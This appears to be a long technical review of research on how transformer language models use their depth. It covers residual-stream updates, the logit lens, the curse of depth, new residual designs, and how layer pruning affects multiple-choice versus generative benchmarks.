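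The simplest defence of the last block is that it serves to predict the next token, not to summarise a text. Suppose two reviews praise the same film, but one breaks off after "I would recommend" and the other after "directed by". A good summary would give them similar vectors, but predicting the next token well requires different ones, because the first review should continue with "it" and the second with a name. Skean and colleagues call the last block "overly specialized" to its training objective, but this is a fault only when the block is used to produce embeddings.

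Skean and colleagues' results for images support this defence. In four vision transformers, including DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet rose all the way to the last block. In a fifth vision model, AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of a picture, accuracy peaked in the middle, as it does in language models. The training objective therefore seems to matter more than whether the data are words or pictures. But predicting in order can't be the only cause, since BERT doesn't do that and its last block wasn't the best either.

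### Smaller updates in the second half

Embedding tasks test the whole stream at a given depth, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured what each block adds to it. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks, and repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models. Most of the results come from ten problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. These contain hundreds of tokens, but they are all the same kind of text. They chose mathematics because earlier work had found it the most sensitive to skipped blocks, so useful late computation should be easier to find there.

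Their first measure is the size of each update relative to the stream it joins:

relative size = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

This stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network and then dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few blocks.

The cosine between the update and the stream changed at the same point. It was near zero in the first block, which suggests that the block added new information from neighbouring words. It was then mostly positive for a stretch, but largely negative for the rest of the first half, so those blocks tended to remove features. From the middle onwards it was positive, so the later blocks mainly strengthened existing features. However, an average cosine can hide new features if the same update also strengthens or erases a larger old one.

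### Effects on the current token and on later ones

Csordás and colleagues tested which blocks depend on one another by skipping one block at a time and measuring how much each later block's update changed. The later updates changed a great deal when the skipped block was in the first half of the model, and much less when it was in the second half. They recorded the largest change over all tokens in ten problems, so averaging can't have hidden a rare but important dependence in those problems.

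Skipping a late block still changed the probabilities of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier block did. The late blocks' updates therefore seem important but largely independent of each other, a little like the fixed additions of toy model A.

However, all but a few blocks at the very top of the second half had almost no effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping a block only up to a chosen position and looking at the positions after it. They infer that late blocks don't compute intermediate results that the model reuses for later tokens.

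That inference needs a qualification because the text stayed fixed during the test. When a model writes freely, its late blocks help choose each word, and that word becomes input for everything that follows. If skipping a late block made the model write "12" instead of "15" halfway through a calculation, the rest of the calculation would change too. The experiment rules out such an effect through the activations, but not through the text.

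The logit lens gave similar results. Around the middle of the network, the lens's predictions began to move towards the final probabilities, and its five most likely tokens began to match the final five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probability distribution. They find it surprising that half the blocks would do this, since in practice only the few most likely tokens matter. But training rewards accurate probabilities for every token, and ordinary text has many places where several continuations are reasonable, so there is good reason for a model to use blocks this way.

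### Harder problems and deeper models

Extra depth should be most useful for problems with several steps, because a block can build only on results from the blocks before it. In a sum such as 4 + 7 − 2, a model that worked from left to right would use the 2 in later blocks than the 4 and the 7. Csordás and colleagues tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the stream with an average at one token and one depth at a time. In their arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, whether they belonged to an earlier or a later step.

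They also calculated a depth score, which averages the positions of the blocks and gives more weight to those with larger effects on later tokens. If e(l) is the effect of block l, then

depth score = (sum of l × e(l)) / (sum of e(l))

If the blocks of a three-block model have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 6, or about 1.7. The score would rise if harder problems used later blocks more, but it didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. There were only 20 questions at each level, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

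The researchers also compared two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 28 and 48 blocks. For every pair of depths, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. The predictions were best when the relative depths matched, so the middle of one model best predicted the middle of the other. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more blocks. This is plausible, but some pattern like this would appear even if they were wrong, because both models start from tokens and end with probabilities for the next one. The larger model could also be doing a small but useful new computation in the part of its stream that the map fails to predict.

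Shallow computation may be a result of training rather than a fixed property of transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of the calculation did use more depth. The models used more of their blocks on the answer when they didn't also have to predict the question, which is mostly unpredictable. Removing that requirement also improved results on multiplications and divisions longer than those in training, from 36% to 63% for a design that reuses its weights at several depths and from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer.

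### Why updates shrink in relation to the stream

Some of the decline in relative size follows from addition alone. Suppose that every update has length 1 and points in an independent random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of their sum:

‖u1 + u2 + … + ul‖² ≈ 1 + 1 + … + 1 = l

After l updates, the stream has length √l, and the latest update is 1/√l as long as the stream. The fourth update is half as long as the resulting stream and turns the stream by 30 degrees, while the sixty-fourth is an eighth as long and turns it by about 7 degrees. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this argument to show that a late block would need an output of length √l to overwrite what earlier blocks have written.

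The assumption of equal size is reasonable at the start of training. Most large language models use Pre-LN, in which each part of a block first rescales its input to a standard size, so the size of the update doesn't depend on the length of the stream. During training, late blocks learn to produce larger updates to some extent, but weight decay discourages the large weights this may require.

Independence is a stronger assumption. If an update has a cosine of c with the stream, the new squared length is

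‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2c‖h‖‖u‖ + ‖u‖²

The stream grows faster when the cosine is positive and more slowly when it is negative. If all the updates pointed the same way, the stream's length would equal the number of updates, and the sixty-fourth update would be 1/64 of the total. Differences in the cosines may be why published growth rates differ. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives a variance that grows in proportion to depth, so the length grows as the square root of depth. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the length as growing in proportion to depth. Neither rate can hold for every trained model, because the cosines depend on what the blocks have learned.

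In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size stayed steady through the first half of the network and then fell abruptly, whereas the square-root argument also predicts a smooth decline from the first block onwards. The stream's growth may contribute to the drop, but something the model learned must determine where it happens.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that Pre-LN is the root cause of weak late blocks. Normalising divides the stream by its standard deviation, σ. As σ grows, a small change in the stream has less effect on the block's update, and the block comes closer to passing its input on unchanged. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance σ² grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. Very late blocks become almost identity functions if the growth is exponential, but not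 necessarily if it is only proportional, so the argument depends on how fast the variance grows in practice. In a small model with 130 million parameters, the variance rose to about 175 in the last block.

A block that is nearly an identity function in this sense can still respond to differences between inputs. Normalisation makes this possible however large the norm of the residual stream is, but the block's response is small compared with what the stream already contains.

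Their best evidence is a pair of 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalise. One used Pre-LN and the other Post-LN, which rescales the stream after each addition, so the stream can't keep growing and older material shrinks. Neighbouring states became more alike towards the end of the stack in the Pre-LN model, whereas the similar states were near the beginning in the Post-LN model, so the placement of the normalisation must have caused the difference. However, Post-LN is hard to train, and in the same paper it failed completely in models with 250 million parameters or more. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also reports, from controlled experiments, that deeper models use their layers less well.

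As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of block l by 1/√l, so the sixty-fourth block receives an input one-eighth the usual size. This lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with 1 billion parameters. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) It also lowered the loss of a model with 7 billion parameters from 2.69 to 2.50 after 20 billion tokens of training.

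Those are substantial gains, but it is unclear whether they come from making the late blocks more useful. In the square-root example, the remedy initially makes the late updates a smaller share of the stream. If update l has a length of 1/√l, the squared length of the stream after 64 updates is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64, or about 4.74, so its length is about 2.18. The last update has a length of 0.125, which is about 1/17 of the stream instead of 1/8. Any increase in the late blocks' influence would have to develop during training.

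Sun and colleagues found signs of this in their 130-million-parameter model, where the scaled version had more distinct late states. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling with three measures of depth use and found no discernible benefit over an ordinary model. If anything, the scaling concentrated computation in earlier blocks. Models that started with few blocks and gained more during training generally used their later blocks more, with or without the scaling. A method designed to improve the late blocks can therefore raise the score without improving them.

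### New residual designs

Several designs published in 2026 change how the updates combine. In *Attention Residuals*, the input to each part of a block is no longer the plain sum of everything before it, but a weighted average:

input(l) = α0 × starting vector + α1 × first update + α2 × second update + …

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. The model calculates them separately for each token, so a late block can draw mainly on an early update. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so the input doesn't grow just because there are more updates.

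Keeping every update available takes a lot of memory in a large model, so the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot also made a version that needs less. It adds up the updates within each group of blocks and takes the weighted average over the groups. They trained it in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Outputs grew steadily with depth in the ordinary version of this model, but rose and fell within each group of three blocks in the new one.

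The new model beat the ordinary one on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. Most gains were small, such as from 73.5% to 74.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest was from 36.9% to 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of only 198 difficult science questions, so chance could account for some of that gain. Across smaller models, the version that needs fewer resources matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. The learned weights were less radical than the design allows, with each part relying most on the output immediately before it, though the starting vector kept some weight throughout.

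The design is spreading. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses the less resource-intensive version, with groups of four blocks. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reconsiders which vectors the model should average.

Other work has revisited the normalisation. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) changed the path that carries the old stream past each block in a Post-LN model. They report stable training with more than 1,000 layers and better results than Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces normalisation with a function with bounded output, and proves that, with suitable settings, the variance stays below that of LayerNorm Scaling.

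*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at increasing depth. LayerNorm Scaling's loss got worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512, while the paper's own method improved almost up to 512. In a separate comparison using the best learning rate for each design, the paper's method still had the lowest loss at every depth. The Pre-LN results are evidence against the strongest version of the curse of depth. A Pre-LN model can evidently still gain from depth well beyond the 80 blocks of Llama 3.1 70B, even if each added block contributes less.

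Very deep vision transformers have a related problem. Han, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Step by Step Network*, measured how much of the original input remains in the stream by dividing the input's standard deviation by the stream's. This ratio averaged about 0.5 in a 122-layer network. In a 482-layer network, it fell almost to zero early in training, when the updates were still mostly noise. Their redesign lets early blocks change only some entries of each vector and carries the rest forward unchanged. This kept the ratio near 0.5 in the deep layers and raised accuracy on both training and test images.

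### Effective depth across model sizes

If the late blocks only refine, a model's effective depth is the point where the refining begins. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters using three definitions of this depth. The first is where the cosine between a block's update and the residual stream turns from negative to positive. The second is where the distance between the logit lens's probabilities and the final ones has fallen to half its maximum or less. The third is where more than 30% of the lens's top five tokens match the final five. The table gives each depth on GSM8K as a share of the model's total depth. The second figure in each cell is for a version trained on the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

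| Parameters | Blocks | Cosine | Logit lens, probabilities | Logit lens, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is a roughly constant share of a model's blocks. Neither training on long reasoning nor harder problems increased it. This suggests that reasoning models give better answers because they write out more steps, rather than because they compute more deeply for each token. That would be consistent with a model using the text it has already written as input for later steps, which the fixed-text experiments leave out.

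The choice of definition matters more than any of these factors. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, refinement begins at 73% of the depth by one definition and 94% by another. By the second definition, at most one of the lens's top five tokens matches the final five until nearly the last block, which is hard to describe as merely refining a prediction. The limits of the lens probably explain some of this delay. The value of 0.07 for one reasoning model also looks like a failure of the measure, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

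### Chains of family relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, found some of the flexibility that the earlier studies had missed. They tested models on short family stories. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, the model has to infer that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. That takes two steps, and the main tests of existing models required up to ten. Each answer was a single token, so the model had to do all the work in one pass through its blocks. The earlier studies had used looser indications of difficulty and averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which may have been easy to predict.

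The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller ones, the logit lens predictions began to favour family words at the same depth for easy and hard stories. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, plausible answers appeared several blocks earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Patching experiments showed that models generally used more blocks to combine information from different words when the chain was longer. The effects were clearer in models the researchers had trained further on the stories.

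This is evidence against a completely fixed computation, but it only partly supports a role for the late blocks. With longer chains, the models often started combining information earlier rather than continuing for longer. In the models trained further under constraints that preserved their general language ability, the additional blocks used were early ones.

In almost all the models, the last blocks made the prediction less certain. Family words were very probable about two-thirds of the way through the network, then became somewhat less probable near the end. In the middle of one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens gave the right answer for up to half of the ten-step stories, but the final output was right only 10% of the time. The model's most likely next token was often a blank to fill in, perhaps because its later training used a different format. The late blocks had made a different continuation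 more likely, but the model had not necessarily lost the relation.

### Tables and three-dimensional scenes

Similar tests on other kinds of transformer help to separate general features of depth from those of language models. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, studied eight transformers that make predictions from tables, such as hospital records. They replaced a run of consecutive blocks with one linear map, which can rotate, stretch and shift vectors but can't apply a different rule to different cases:

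h(end) ≈ W × h(start) + b

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Replacing half the blocks lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.002 in every model. Three of the models stayed within a median of 0.007 of their full AUROC with only one block left.

When Cannistraci and Vogt kept one block and left out the others without putting a linear map in their place, most of the models fell to the level of guessing. The missing blocks were therefore necessary, but their computation was simple enough for a linear map to imitate. Similarity between states poorly predicted which blocks a linear map could replace. In one model, the last block's output was the least similar to the other blocks' outputs, yet a linear map could replace that block completely.

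The researchers fitted the map to each dataset separately, using at most 500 rows, so it had to imitate the blocks only on that dataset. This is an easier task than the original blocks perform, since they handle many datasets. A map fitted to one set of intensive-care records worked almost as well on another, but maps transferred less well between tables with different columns. Depth also mattered more for some tasks than for others. Among the models that attend along only one dimension of the table, keeping one block caused the largest average loss, 0.128, on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule.

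Networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs differ from large language models in which blocks they can spare. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) deleted every possible run of consecutive blocks, one at a time, from three such networks, making 3,018 deletions in all. The networks tolerated long deletions near the beginning and shorter ones near the end, but deletions that reached across the middle did more harm. With linear corrections fitted on 100 scenes, the networks remained about as accurate with up to 44% of their blocks removed.

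In language models, by contrast, researchers have usually found the removable blocks in the middle and late parts of the stack. The difference may arise partly because the count of blocks starts later in the 3D networks. These networks first pass each photograph through a separate image encoder, and Zhang and colleagues deleted blocks only from the part that combines the views. The earliest of those blocks receive features that another transformer has already processed, while the first block of a language model receives little more than the identity of each token.

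## Language models that keep their multiple-choice scores after blocks are removed

If the late blocks of a language model mostly adjust probabilities, deleting some of them should do little harm. Two groups tested this in 2024, and both found that a model could lose a quarter or more of its blocks and still do about as well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In later studies, similarly pruned models did much worse on tasks that require a written answer.

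### Choosing which blocks to remove

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked blocks by a measure they call Block Influence:

Block Influence of block l = 1 − average cosine between h(l) and h(l+1)

Here h(l) is the stream on entry to the block, h(l+1) is the stream on exit, and the average is over the tokens in a sample of text. A block that leaves the direction of the stream unchanged scores zero. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring blocks and joined the rest without retraining. With nine of its 32 blocks removed, Llama 2 7B's MMLU score fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%. Its score on yes-or-no questions about a passage rose from 71.6% to 74.7%.

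A block with low Block Influence barely changes the direction of the residual stream, but its update may still be important. Late blocks tend to score low partly because the stream's norm has grown by the time it reaches them, so an update of a given size changes its direction less.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the single run of consecutive blocks with the smallest angle between its input and output vectors. They "healed" the model with a little further training on ordinary web text. As they removed more blocks, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the blocks in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

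An even simpler rule, deleting the deepest blocks except the last, worked nearly as well after healing. Men and colleagues found that deleting the last block from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Almost all of the increase came from losing the block's feed-forward part, which they think works as part of the unembedding.

### Ranking four letters and writing an answer

Both papers also contain evidence that removing blocks damages the models. In the models that Gromov and colleagues healed, the error in predicting the next token rose steadily as blocks were removed, even while MMLU stayed flat. When Men and colleagues removed nine blocks from a copy of Llama 2 7B with its weights stored at lower precision, its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, but its MMLU score barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%. The ordinary version's score on XSum, which asks for a short summary of a news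 article, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

MMLU can miss this damage because the model usually doesn't have to write an answer. Instead, the scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives the four option letters and takes the highest as its answer. Suppose the right answer is B, and an intact model gives B a probability of 70% and each of the other letters 10%. If pruning reduces these to 4% and 2%, with the remaining 90% going to irrelevant tokens, the model still gets the mark, although it would hardly ever write "B".

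Errors can also accumulate when a model writes a long answer, which is the explanation Men and colleagues suggest. If each token of a 200-token solution independently has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, 82% of solutions will be free of fatal mistakes. At 1%, only 13% will be.

But the format of the test can't be the whole explanation. Gromov and colleagues found that as soon as they removed any blocks, Llama 2 70B got worse at both GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Yet accuracy stayed fairly flat on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning first. They suggest that the deeper blocks matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge. The written version of MMLU supports this only weakly, because even the intact model scored only about 43% on it, compared with 69% on the ordinary version.

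### Retraining a pruned model on its own answers

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, studied how much performance a pruned model can recover with modest resources. They removed about a quarter of the blocks from four instruction-tuned models, then trained each pruned model on the intact version's answers to tens of thousands of prompts. This worked much better than training on the answers supplied with the prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised average performance on generative tasks from 32.2% to 63.4% of the intact model's level.

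The table shows how much of its original performance each model kept when the researchers used Block Influence to choose which blocks to remove. The classification column averages seven multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. The generative column averages GSM8K, two programming tests and XSum.

| Model | Classification | Generative | GSM8K alone | XSum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 87.6% |
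| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 6.6% |

These percentages make the classification results look better than they are. Random guessing on all seven tests would keep about half of Llama's average, but it would score almost nothing on GSM8K or the programming tests. Qwen's MMLU score fell from about 74% to 40%, more than two-thirds of the way down to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score, so it is the clearer example of a model that keeps its multiple-choice scores after blocks are removed.

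The Llama results also show that the classification average reveals little about a pruned model. When the researchers removed blocks from the end of the stack instead of those with the lowest Block Influence, Llama kept almost the same share of its classification performance, 89.5%. But it kept only 36.6% of its generative performance, and 2.9% on XSum.

The researchers then tried to restore GSM8K performance. They had each intact model write eight solutions to every problem in the GSM8K training set, then trained all the weights of its pruned version on those solutions. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Mistral's training data was poor, since only 42.6% of its solutions were correct. For Qwen and Llama, 94.3% and 86.0% of the solutions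 were correct, so wrong solutions can't explain most of their shortfall.

Shrestha and colleagues describe this as a favourable setting for recovery, but it wasn't the best one for every model. The pruned Llama peaked at 51.5% on GSM8K here, below the 60.1% it had already reached after the general training summarised in the table. Mistral had reached about 18% after that general training. The broader set of prompts may have been more useful because the GSM8K training set has only about 7,500 distinct problems.

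### Lost arithmetic and unmatched brackets

To find out what the models had lost, Shrestha and colleagues removed one block at a time, without retraining. Removing some blocks, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, made little difference. Removing others, at depths that varied by model, caused sharp drops in scores on GSM8K and a programming test. XSum scores were mostly stable.

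Pruned models often repeat themselves, but that doesn't account for all the failures. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text was still largely fluent. With block 24 removed, Mistral rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its score didn't fall. Another failure involved basic arithmetic. A pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens each laying 6 eggs a day, but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364 and 364 × 7 as 2,448.

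The researchers therefore tested arithmetic without requiring any writing. They gave the models 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", followed by "Answer:", and checked which digit from 0 to 9 had the highest probability as the next token. Across Llama, Qwen and Mistral, removing a quarter of the blocks cut average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining raised it only to 51.1%. Qwen scored 96% before removal, 37% after it and 74% after retraining. When it wrote free-form answers to the same questions, the corresponding scores were 80%, 22% and 59%.

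The pruned models' failure on the digit test is the best evidence that pruning damages more than the ability to write at length. The test is in effect multiple choice with ten options, scored much like MMLU. The models fail it because they have to calculate the answer, whereas many MMLU questions only require recall of a fact.

Pruned models also made programming errors that suggested a similar loss, such as writing `arr[n - 1 - i)`, where a round bracket closes a square one. In a controlled test, Qwen had to supply the one missing closing bracket in each of 200 short Python expressions. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 40% after pruning and recovered only to 49.5%. Choosing at random among the three kinds of bracket would give about 33%.

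Arithmetic explains only part of the damage on GSM8K, however, because most of the additional errors were in reasoning. The researchers had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify 100 wrong answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Arithmetic-only errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic-only errors stayed about the same, at 67 and 66. But the pruned model got about 71% of the problems wrong, compared with 11% for the intact one, so per 100 problems, arithmetic-only errors rose from about 1.5 to 16 and logic-only errors from about 7 to 47.

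The deletions also don't show that arithmetic takes place in the blocks whose removal harms it, because later blocks receive unfamiliar input when an earlier one is missing and may fail at calculations they could otherwise do. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their error counts describe behaviour and don't identify a mechanism.

### The same questions scored in three ways

GSM8K and MMLU differ in both content and format. To separate content from format, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, kept the MMLU questions and changed only the scoring. They removed one block at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, then scored each model in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the answer options, used the probability of a continuation of the text, and had the model write freely until it reached a final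 answer.

Under both probability-based scoring methods, only removing the earliest blocks did much harm. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep blocks also caused substantial drops. The questions required the same knowledge under every method, so the usual way of scoring MMLU had missed some of the damage.

Some of the extra loss may be superficial, since a model that knows the answer can fail to state it in a form the scoring program recognises. The result seems to conflict with the flat scores that Gromov and colleagues found when Llama 2 70B wrote out its reasoning, but their model was much larger, and they had healed it after removing the blocks. Scoring written answers is therefore more sensitive to damage in some models, but it won't necessarily expose damage in all of them.

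The contrast is greater in mathematics. Removing block 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3 8B caused some of its largest losses on GSM8K, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points. Switching off a single attention head in block 35 could lower accuracy by about 60 points.

A stable MMLU score after pruning therefore doesn't show that the missing blocks were useless. The intact model's MMLU score also couldn't show whether those blocks did arithmetic, matched brackets or did nothing, because it was nearly the same without them. On MMLU, the pruned blocks look like the first block of toy model C, which adds nothing. On GSM8K, they look more like the first block of A or B, where removal changes the answer, but the drop in the score doesn't show which of those two they resemble.

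### Longer reasoning after pruning

Recent models often answer hard problems better when they write out more reasoning first. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested whether pruned models still benefit from this. They removed one to three blocks from Qwen3 8B and one or two from s1.1-7B, a model trained on long worked solutions. They gave the models between 512 and 8,192 tokens to reason about difficult science and mathematics problems.

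With one block missing, Qwen3 8B still largely improved as it reasoned for longer. With two or three missing, its accuracy fell sharply and extra reasoning helped little. The other model lost much of the benefit of longer reasoning after a single deletion. The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, averaged over three ways of removing or merging blocks.

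| Blocks removed | 512 tokens of reasoning | 8,192 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 35.2% | 44.8% |
| Two | 7.8% | 14.8% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so each gain amounts to two or three problems. The gap between the rows is much larger than these gains. MMLU accuracy, by contrast, declined only gradually as the researchers removed more blocks.

The pruned models often got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token phrase appeared at least ten times. After pruning by Block Influence, the share of looping answers from Qwen3 8B rose from 10% to 40% with one block missing and to 100% with two. Discouraging repetition while the model wrote didn't help. With one block missing, the strongest penalty on repeated tokens cut accuracy at the longest reasoning length from 47.8% to 12.2%.

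Training the pruned models on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops, but it didn't generally restore the benefit of longer reasoning. An important step in one AIME problem is finding that a certain prime is 17. A pruned s1.1-7B found 17 and then repeated the same line about it until it reached its length limit. After further training, it wrote a tidy solution based on the wrong prime, 11, and answered 5 instead of 110.

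Recovery also depended on which blocks were removed. When Wang and colleagues removed two blocks near the end of Qwen3 8B and retrained it lightly, it scored 93.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 56.7% on the AIME. Those are the best results from five training settings, selected using the same problems, and the other four settings scored between 20.0% and 46.7% on the AIME. Still, the results suggest that losing two blocks does not always destroy long reasoning.

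The choice of blocks to remove depends on the sample text used to calculate Block Influence. In Qwen3 8B, blocks 20 and 17 scored lowest on text from books, but blocks 2 and 3 scored lowest on mathematics problems. The ranking of blocks in Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

### Recovery with more data and computing power

Shrestha and colleagues gave the pruned Qwen ten times as much training, on a million of the intact model's answers. It then kept 53.6% of its original GSM8K performance instead of 32.9%, but did worse on XSum and one of the programming tests. The average over the four generative tasks rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%. The researchers don't conclude that recovery is impossible.

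In a much larger attempt for Nvidia's Minitron project, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Llama 3.1 8B from 32 blocks to 16 (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*). They then trained the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to match the intact model's probabilities, a method called distillation. They also made a model of the same size by keeping all 32 blocks and narrowing each one. The table shows the scores after distillation alone and after further training in mathematics, programming and following instructions.

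| Test | Intact model | 16 blocks | 32 narrower blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, after distillation | 65.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K, after distillation | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |
| MMLU, after further training | 69.4% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| GSM8K, after further training | 83.8% | 71.1% | 79.8% |
| HumanEval (programming), after further training | 72.6% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

The two smaller models have the same number of parameters, and their MMLU scores differ by less than two points after distillation. But their GSM8K scores differ by 24 points, so losing depth must have done harm beyond the loss of size. Further training closed much of that gap. The 16-block model's 71.1% is much better than the smaller studies would suggest, although still below the scores of both other models. Both smaller models did badly at programming, which suggests that size mattered more than depth there.

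Shrestha and colleagues tested the public version of the 16-block model, which had not received the further training. After they trained it on the intact model's answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. On the digit test, the original Llama had scored 58% and the pruned model 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They report that the pruned model still had a substantial deficit after distillation and their own training. They treat this as suggestive evidence, because Minitron differs from their experiments in how many blocks were removed, how the blocks were chosen and how the model was trained afterwards.

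The weights that a pruned model inherits may matter less with enough training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a 32-block model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its blocks and trained it on another 50 billion. The pruned model averaged 64.4% on eight question-answering tests. A 16-block model that started from random weights scored lower after 50 billion tokens, at 60.7%, but higher after 250 billion, at 66.2%. The larger amount matches the total used to train the pruned model and its parent. These tests don't require a model to write anything, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with arithmetic or long solutions.

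Removing neurons within blocks can cause the same problem. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes removing a quarter of Qwen3 8B's parameters by cutting neurons from its feed-forward parts. The model's AIME accuracy fell from 61.4% to 2.2%, and distillation raised it to 41.7%. When the researchers chose the neurons using the model's own written answers, accuracy fell only to 25.7%, and distillation raised it to 48.5%. Better choices about what to remove may therefore help as much as more training.

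Training with more data and computing power, particularly on mathematics and programming, would probably narrow the gap further. But as with the medical networks, even a full recovery wouldn't show that the removed blocks had contributed nothing, because the remaining blocks could have learned to do what the removed ones did.

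## Tests of the same block that disagree

The pruning studies mostly judged blocks by deleting them. Other tests for redundancy can lead to different conclusions about the same block. Garcia (2026) compared two of them in *No Free Swap*. A replacement test overwrites one block's weights with a copy of another's, so the copied block runs twice and the overwritten one doesn't run at all. An interchange test swaps two blocks, so both still run, but in a different order.

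### Copying a block and exchanging two

Garcia measured the effect of each change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original model's probabilities for the next token, p, with the altered model's, q:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. If the original model gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the altered one gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.08. Garcia calls two blocks strongly similar if the average divergence is below 0.05, and conditionally similar if it is below 0.10. Either block can replace the other, and Garcia uses the higher of the two averages.

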